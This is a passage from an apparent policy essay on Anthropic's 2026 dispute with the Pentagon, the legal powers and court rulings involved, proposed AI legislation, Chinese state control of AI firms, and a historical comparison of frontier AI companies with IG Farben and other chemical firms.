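The dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, is the clearest test so far of whether an American AI firm can refuse government demands. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California gives the fullest account and sets out the undisputed facts.

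American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. In July 2025 the Department of Defense gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms of use for military customers allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but not mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits and could not see how the military used the model.

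That autumn the department asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. It said that Claude was not reliable enough for use in combat without human control and that surveillance law had not kept up with AI. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

On 24 February 2026 Hegseth met Amodei and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department and its partners, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. This account comes from Anthropic's head of policy, who attended the meeting, and the government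 did not dispute it in court.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the military six months to phase them out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial dealings with the company. The formal letter arrived on 4 March and was much narrower. Amodei (2026) writes in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that it covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of the department's contracts.

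Amodei called the two threats contradictory because one treated Anthropic as a danger and the other Claude as essential. The government could have answered that an army may depend on a tool and still distrust its maker. That would be a reason to force the maker to supply the tool, or to replace it in an orderly way, but would hardly explain banning contractors from buying Claude for unrelated civilian work. On 4 March, the day after the department completed the designation, one of its under secretaries was still negotiating and wrote to Amodei that they were "very close".

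### What the Defense Production Act allows

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War, to let the president direct private industry for national defence. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, separates several powers in it:

- Under Title I, the government can make a company fill its orders before anyone else's. It uses this power routinely, including for software.
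- Title I also lets the president require a capable company to accept a contract, and allocate materials, services and facilities on conditions he considers necessary. Governments have used the allocation power little since the Korean War, though they used it for medical supplies during the Covid pandemic.
- Title VII lets the government collect information. President Biden used it to make AI companies report on their training runs and safety tests, in an order that the government has since rescinded.

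Another part, Title III, lets the government offer loans and purchase commitments to expand production, much as the Reich guaranteed the price of the IG's gasoline.

Whether the Act could have settled the quarrel with Anthropic depends on what Hegseth wanted. If he wanted the same model without the contractual limits, the government could argue that it was only changing the terms of sale, and the Act allows allocation "upon such conditions" as the president thinks necessary. Anthropic could answer that the limits were part of its product and that it sold Claude to no one without them. Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the wording slightly favours the government. His view carries some weight because he later filed a brief on Anthropic's side.

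Forcing Anthropic to retrain Claude would have been harder to defend, because a retrained model looks like a new product, and a federal regulation normally lets companies reject priority orders for things they do not supply. Courts have also become sceptical of officials who claim vast powers from vague laws. In 2016 a New York magistrate judge refused to make Apple help the FBI unlock an iPhone, though the government was relying on a much weaker law. Forced retraining might also violate the First Amendment if courts decide that a company expresses its values in how it trains a model.

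The government may not need to win these arguments to get what it wants. Refusing an order under the Act can be a crime, so a company would probably comply under protest and sue, and the threat of an order might be enough to persuade it to settle. Hegseth did not carry out his threat.

Phillips (2026), in *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency*, reported in September that the Act would expire in December 2026 unless Congress renewed it. Trump said that the Act and other existing laws already let him rein in dangerous AI, but experts warned that nobody had tested these laws on frontier models. Title I mainly helps a government get more of something, or get it sooner, so using it to stop a model would stretch its purpose.

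### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the department had relied on two laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on 27 August on nearly all its claims. The law in her case concerns the risk that an adversary will sabotage a military system, and the evidence showed that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down a model once the military had installed it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so its remaining argument was that it could not trust the company. Lin found that officials had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising them and had denied it a fair process. She added that the department was free to buy AI from someone else.

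In the other case, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one on 25 September to uphold the designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Judge Gregory Katsas held that weighing the risks of a new technology was the secretary's responsibility. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, quotes the ruling as finding "ample support" for the label. In April the same court had refused to suspend the designation because it did not want to manage the military's AI supply during a war.

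The government's best argument concerns reliability more than sabotage. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute, accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but objects to a critical supplier keeping control over lawful military uses. His objection has some support in an official's sworn statement that Anthropic had told the department to call it in real time if it needed an exception. MeriTalk quotes the acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, as saying similarly that operational control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company".

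This is a strong argument for choosing another supplier but a weaker one for applying a label designed for saboteurs, because a supplier that states its limits in a contract is not hiding anything.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Vincent (2026) reports in *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight* that seventeen former officials from both parties backed the request and warned of a threat to "all defense contractors". Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably grant the request, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that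 favoured the executive. The request was still pending when he wrote on 20 November. Until the court acts, the designation under the second law stands, despite Anthropic's victory in California.

### Defence contracts with the other leading firms

The Pentagon had alternatives to Anthropic. In the summer of 2025, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI also received agreements worth up to $200 million each. By February 2026, according to Rozenshtein, other leading companies had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, and xAI had also accepted them for classified work.

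OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of the ban on Anthropic. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the agreement reflected principles against domestic mass surveillance and for human responsibility in the use of force. Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater" in a staff memo that soon leaked, and he later apologised for the tone. If Altman's description is right, the two companies wanted similar limits, and the dispute was largely over whether a supplier could insist on limits stricter than the law. Some OpenAI and Google employees filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the Washington case.

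In June the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements for Claude, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026) reported that by September the Pentagon had begun using frontier models tuned for the military and planned to move all its classified work off Claude by October. Anthropic's refusal therefore kept its model out of uses the company opposed, but the military replaced Claude in about seven months.

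Other agencies kept dealing with the company. In April, the National Security Agency and NASA were starting to use Mythos, a newer Anthropic model with strong cybersecurity skills, according to news reports that the California court cited.

### Bills and proposals to block dangerous models

Most of the bills before Congress would increase the government's power to restrain AI firms. *The strongest AI bills yet*, published by the news site Transformer in December 2026, describes three major proposals, none of which is law. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, have it evaluate frontier models, and let the government block dangerous ones. They would also leave stronger state laws in force.

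Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would make companies get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would go furthest by putting government evaluators inside the companies and letting the government limit how fast their models improve. It would also make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to outsiders. But most of its measures would not begin for 18 months, and models go out of date in months.

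Amodei asked for much of this himself. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, from November 2026, he proposed compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the labs and government power to block risky training. He also wanted developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build its successor, though he opposes a general pause. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg*. The charge has some merit, because an established company can afford heavy testing more easily than a new one. But the plan would also let the government stop Anthropic's own training runs, which is a lot to give up for an advantage over smaller rivals.

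Amodei wants the state to have more power to restrain his company, but he resists its power to direct the company. The Pentagon wanted that power to direct, and Sacks opposed Amodei's plan for more restraint.

| Measure | How it restrains a firm | How it directs a firm's output |
|---|---|---|
| "Any lawful use" contracts | No restraint | The military can choose any lawful use |
| Supply chain designation | Shuts the firm out of certain defence work | Only through the threat of using it |
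| Defense Production Act | Can divert supplies from other customers | Puts government orders first and may compel new contracts |
| The three bills | Could block a dangerous model | Not their purpose |
| Public ownership | Complete control | Complete control |

Officials can also use the power to restrict a company to make it do what they want. The supply chain designation only excludes a supplier, but Hegseth threatened Anthropic with it to get different terms. A regulator that could block models might likewise delay one until the company accepted a defence contract. Published criteria and a quick appeal to the courts would make this harder, though the two rulings on Anthropic show how differently judges can treat national security claims.

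### How China directs its AI firms

China's government has power over mostly private AI firms through both regulation and shareholdings. Under rules that took effect in August 2023, AI services that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. Their output must uphold "core socialist values", so the state partly decides what the models may produce. State-backed investors also hold 1 percent stakes, called golden shares, in subsidiaries of companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba. These stakes can come with a board seat, which gives the state far more influence than a 1 percent shareholder would normally have.

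Chinese officials also intervene in what the firms buy. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that China's internet regulator had told the country's largest technology companies to stop buying a chip that the American company Nvidia had designed for China. The order helped Chinese chip makers but left AI developers with fewer ways to get computing power.

China may restrict AI exports next. On 16 October 2026 its commerce ministry proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. The draft would cover running restricted models abroad, but not foreigners' access to them through websites and apps. It would also exempt technology that firms have already made public. Until the final list takes effect, firms must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules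 and the Future of Chinese AI*.

None of this amounts to central planning of research. The Chinese AI developer DeepSeek, for example, grew out of a private hedge fund. Beijing can call on its firms, as American supporters of partnership say, but the order on Nvidia chips suggests that state direction can also hold them back. A Chinese firm that objected would have much less protection than Anthropic, which could refuse in public and take the Pentagon to court.

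## Where the comparison with AI firms holds and where it fails

Writers have begun to use the IG as a warning about American technology companies. Knox (2026) argues in *How Monopoly Fascism Rose Again* that monopolies fuelled fascism in Germany and could do the same in the United States. *In Democracy Journal*, a notice from the Institute for Local Self-Reliance, an American anti-monopoly group, calls the IG his case study. His main modern example is Amazon, whose cloud computing business supports many of the immigration police's operations. But he writes about large technology companies in general, and nobody seems to have published a detailed comparison between the IG and frontier AI firms.

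The IG's history does suggest an argument about them, with four premises:

1. A state can enlist one dominant dual-use firm more easily than many small ones.
2. State guarantees make the firm dependent on the state.
3. A dependent firm cannot refuse what the state asks for next.
4. The firm's managers and staff will not stop it.

On this argument, a democracy should keep such firms dispersed, or limit by law what a government can make them do, before a bad government takes office. This version of the argument is inferred from the IG's record and is not any author's published position.

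In 1950 Congress passed the Celler-Kefauver Act, which let the government block kinds of mergers that earlier law didn't cover. According to Crane, its sponsors relied heavily on the findings of the American trustbusters in Germany. Emanuel Celler read out a report claiming that German monopolies "brought Hitler to power". The evidence on donations does not support that claim. A merger law like this would have done little to limit the growth of OpenAI or Anthropic, which grew mainly by raising money and hiring people.

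### How concentrated the frontier is

The number of firms that matter depends on what is measured. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) counts business ties between companies and notes that weighting them by revenue would probably show more concentration. *Artificial Intelligence: Supply-Chain Chokepoints and the Reach of Industrial Policy* (2026) counts the developers of frontier models and measures traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many competing models. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) estimates shares of the market for running models.

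*2026: The State of Enterprise AI*, a report by the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, looks at spending instead, drawing on a survey of nearly 400 American business decision-makers. According to a Chinese news summary, Yue's *Global enterprise AI spending reaches $176.8 billion* (2026), Anthropic receives 55 percent of what businesses spend on direct access to language models, OpenAI 31 percent and Google 9 percent. Summing the squares of those shares gives 4,067 points on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, and the remaining firms can add at most 25.

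| What is counted | Index | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Business ties of AI model companies, 2026 | 360 | *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* |
| Frontier models, by developer, 2025 | 490 | *Artificial Intelligence* |
| Use through OpenRouter, 2026 | 1,150 | *Artificial Intelligence* |
| Market for running models, early 2026 | 2,086 | *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* |
| Business spending on model access, 2026 | about 4,070 | Menlo Ventures' shares |
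| Frontier models, by developer's country, 2026 | 5,539 | *Artificial Intelligence* |

Spending is probably the best guide to which firms a government would want, since businesses pay most for the models they find most useful. By spending, the frontier is more concentrated than German dyeing patents were under the IG, at 3,323 points, although patents and spending are not strictly comparable. But the leaders change much faster. Google's share of the spending fell from 21 to 9 percent in a year, and *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* finds that OpenAI's share of the wider market fell from 65 to 34 percent in three years.

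It is less clear that concentration makes AI firms easy to enlist. Crane himself thinks the Nazis' control through cartels came less from the size of firms than from "a culture of business collusion rather than competition". AI firms compete hard, and the American military has enlisted them anyway. Jacobin's *How Big Tech Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Bombs* (2026) points out that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic all opposed military uses of AI at the start of 2024 and had all changed course within a year. Competition may even have helped the Pentagon when it wanted to replace Anthropic.

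The premise fits AI hardware better. Frey (2025), in *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI's Promise*, puts Nvidia's share of the specialised chips used to train language models at about 92 percent. A government that wanted to direct the whole industry could start with one chip maker, much as the Nazis could reach an industry through its cartel.

### Models are easier to copy than factories

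The IG had factories and experience that nobody else could reproduce quickly. Standard Oil had the recipe for Buna S but did not know how to make it on an industrial scale. A trained AI model, by contrast, is a file of numbers called weights, and anyone with the file and enough computers can run it. Competitors can also train a new model on an existing one's answers without seeing its weights.

Some developers publish their models' weights. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best open-weight model, which is Chinese, was about three months behind the best closed models, and that the best American open-weight model was about six months behind. The research group Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months in October. Businesses still pay for the closed models' lead. By Menlo's figures, open-weight models account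 for 19 percent of the text that American companies process with AI but only 4 percent of the spending.

Copying weakens a firm's power to refuse, because a government could use an open-weight model that is a few months older. It also reduces what a government gains by capturing a firm, since the firm's lead would soon disappear unless its staff kept working. And it makes dispersal a poor safeguard on its own, because once a model's weights are public, nobody can refuse a government that wants to use it for mass surveillance.

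### How much the firms depend on government money

Menlo estimates that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together now receive $122.7 billion a year from businesses. If the Pentagon had paid the full $600 million of its 2025 agreements with them in a single year, that would have equaled about half a percent of this revenue. The government share is higher, because this figure leaves out civilian agencies, other governments and contractors that resell the models. But the share would have to be many times higher before losing government business threatened any of the three.

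Cloud companies have more at stake. Knox writes that Amazon won a $2.5 billion contract in June 2026 to supply cloud services to the Department of Homeland Security.

Revenue can understate dependence, however. The IG earned most of its revenue from dyes and medicines, but Leuna's need for state support tied the company to the Nazi government. An AI data centre, by contrast, can serve any customer who wants computing, at least while private demand lasts. Menlo calculates that businesses now spend $1.70 on using AI for every dollar that goes into developing models.

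State guarantees do not bind the leading AI firms today, but they could if capital ran short. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, lists the ability of capital markets to finance up to $9 trillion of investment over five years among the main limits on the AI race. If investors stopped paying, a firm with half-built data centres would be in much the same position as Bosch in 1932, and a government guarantee would look attractive to both the firm and the government.

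### Whether firms and their staff can refuse

A firm probably has more to lose by refusing as its dependence grows, but the claim that a dependent firm cannot refuse is too strong. Even the IG held back on some projects and, as far as is known, faced nothing worse than state-backed competition.

Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms does not test this version, because the company depended on private customers. A few months later, its valuation was nearing $1 trillion, ahead of OpenAI's $862 billion, according to The New Republic. Investors evidently did not think the lost defence work mattered much. A better test would be a refusal by a firm that had relied on a federal guarantee to build its data centres.

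Amodei's refusal is also a counterexample to the premise that managers will not stop the firm. Staff at AI companies have also been more outspoken than the IG's were. In July 2026 more than 1,100 of them signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the American government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81*. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had left OpenAI and called its culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports.

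Elite AI engineers and data scientists have more bargaining power than the IG's chemists had. Ferguson thinks they number only in the hundreds, so a firm would notice losing even a few dozen, and they can go to a competitor. A German dye chemist who objected to his employer in 1937 had few other places to work.

But most of this dissent is about how fast and how safely the firms develop AI, not about what governments do with it. The July letter asked the state to do more. Employees of OpenAI and Google came closer to challenging government use when they supported Anthropic in court, but their own companies kept supplying the Pentagon. Resignations also leave decisions to the people who stay. At the IG, Krauch, who was keener than Bosch to work with the state, gained power after Bosch stepped down.

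### Courts and newspapers

Companies in Nazi Germany, including the steelmakers who opposed Göring in 1937, could not appeal to an independent court or a free press, whereas Anthropic published its refusal and sued. This is the most important difference between the two cases, and it makes any direct comparison between the Pentagon and Göring misleading.

It is less of an objection to setting limits in advance, because that argument concerns what happens if those institutions weaken. German institutions did not all collapse the day Hitler took office, and IG Farben was already paying his party while he still needed other parties' votes.

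Knox believes the United States is already moving that way. He describes Amazon's $1 million donation to Trump's inauguration fund, its later federal contracts, and the government's approval of mergers. These are good evidence that large companies want the president's favour, but much weaker evidence of approaching dictatorship, because companies also court politicians in healthy democracies.

### Britain's ICI and America's DuPont

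Britain and the United States had chemical champions too. Four British companies merged in 1926 to form Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), largely to compete with the IG. ICI also made gasoline from coal, at Billingham in the north of England, and in 1934 Parliament guaranteed such fuel a tax advantage over imported oil. During the war, ICI ran poison gas factories for the government and took part in early British work on the atomic bomb.

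DuPont, the largest American explosives maker, had been wary of arms work since a Senate inquiry in the 1930s into First World War profits. Yet in 1942 it agreed to build and run the Hanford plants that made plutonium for the atomic bomb, in return for its costs plus a one-dollar fee. It gave up the work soon after the war.

The history of both companies supports the premise that a state can easily enlist a dominant firm. Within a year of the Leuna contract, ICI accepted a fuel subsidy much like IG Farben's, but from an elected government. But neither company built a factory with concentration camp prisoners, for the obvious reason that neither government ran such camps. Firms of the same kind, with similar technology and state support, acted very differently under different governments.

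We cannot conclude from IG Farben that industrial concentration leads to crimes like those at Monowitz. At most, the case suggests that a concentrated industry is useful to whatever government is in power. A democracy should worry about this more if it is likely to get a very bad government, but it also has to weigh that risk against the help a large firm can give in a war, as ICI and DuPont did in the Second World War.

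### What one case can prove

IG Farben is famous because it served a murderous dictatorship, so its case is a poor guide to how often dominant chemical firms end up doing so. Estimating that would require listing all the dominant dual-use firms of the period, including those with uneventful histories, and counting how many served such a regime.

Adding more cases from dictatorships does not help. Knox mentions cartels or monopolies that worked with Franco in Spain, the fascists in Italy and Pinochet in Chile, but he chose them all because the government was authoritarian. ICI and DuPont are useful because they come from outside that group, though two more firms are still far too few to give a rate.

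Researchers who compare AI with nuclear weapons have met the same difficulty. In some of the 43 works reviewed in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), they warn that they have only one history to study and cannot see how it might have gone otherwise. Hatz argues that an analogy between two things that are not very alike can still be useful, because it can supply concepts, draw attention to approaches that failed, and make bold policies easier to discuss. By that standard, the IG case is most useful as a source of questions to ask about any contract between an AI firm and a government, such as who asked for the project and who bears the risk.

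Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) warn in *The Digital Gorilla* of an "analogy trap", in which lawmakers treat AI as a product, a platform or a piece of infrastructure and then see only the problems that category already has. Their proposal to treat some AI systems as actors in society, alongside people, firms and the state, is contestable, but the IG comparison clearly hides a problem in this way. Gasoline and rubber did nothing until someone used them, so the only question was who controlled the factories. With AI, a firm and a government could agree completely about what a model should do and still find that it does something else.

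### The opposite worry

Ferguson fears that governments are too weak to control the AI companies. Writing in June 2026, he described a race between perhaps five firms that nobody meaningfully regulates. In March, the White House had asked Congress not to create a new federal body to regulate AI. The federal office that evaluates models had a budget of $10 million, which he says is less than a top firm pays one senior researcher. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, had raised more than $125 million to oppose regulation.

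The three proposals now in Congress show that the AI companies have not silenced their opponents, but the companies do have more money and expertise. The IG never had this kind of influence outside its own field.

A firm can be too powerful for its regulator to control and still be vulnerable to a president. In February 2026 the American government had almost no rules for frontier models, yet Trump could bar federal agencies from using Anthropic's with a single order. Fortune (2026) reports that critics have long warned of "industrial capture", in which a few companies develop powerful AI in close cooperation with governments. Neither side would need to dominate the other, and the public might have little say.

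### A breakup without an occupation

The Allies had advantages in breaking up IG Farben that no elected government would have with an AI firm. They had confiscated the company, they answered to no German court, and their occupation zones had already separated its main plants. They also did not mind if German industry fell behind for a few years. An American government would have to prove that a company had broken the law, and critics would argue at every stage that a breakup would help China. The AI Now Institute replies that promoting national monopolies does not necessarily make a country more competitive.

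Peacetime breakups have worked. Frey credits American antitrust action against IBM and AT&T with opening the markets in which the software industry and the internet grew. But the AT&T case took about ten years from lawsuit to breakup, and a frontier model is out of date within months.

It is also hard to see where an AI developer could be split. Poege's evidence that invention increased after the IG's division comes from a company whose works already had their own laboratories, products and managers. An AI developer puts much of its effort into training a few very large models. Each successor could receive a copy of the latest model, much as the IG's successors received licences to its patents, but they would have to divide the computers and researchers, so each could train only a smaller model next time. Separating model development from cloud computing would be easier at a company like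 Google, which does both. That might help competitors, but the model developer would remain just as useful to an army.

The earlier breakup of DuPont in the United States suggests what a government might do when it needs the company it is dividing. In 1912 a federal court split DuPont's explosives business and created two competitors, Hercules and Atlas. Army and navy officers did not want military gunpowder production divided, and the court let DuPont keep all of it. A government that relied on an AI firm's models for defence would have the same reason to keep that part of the business whole.
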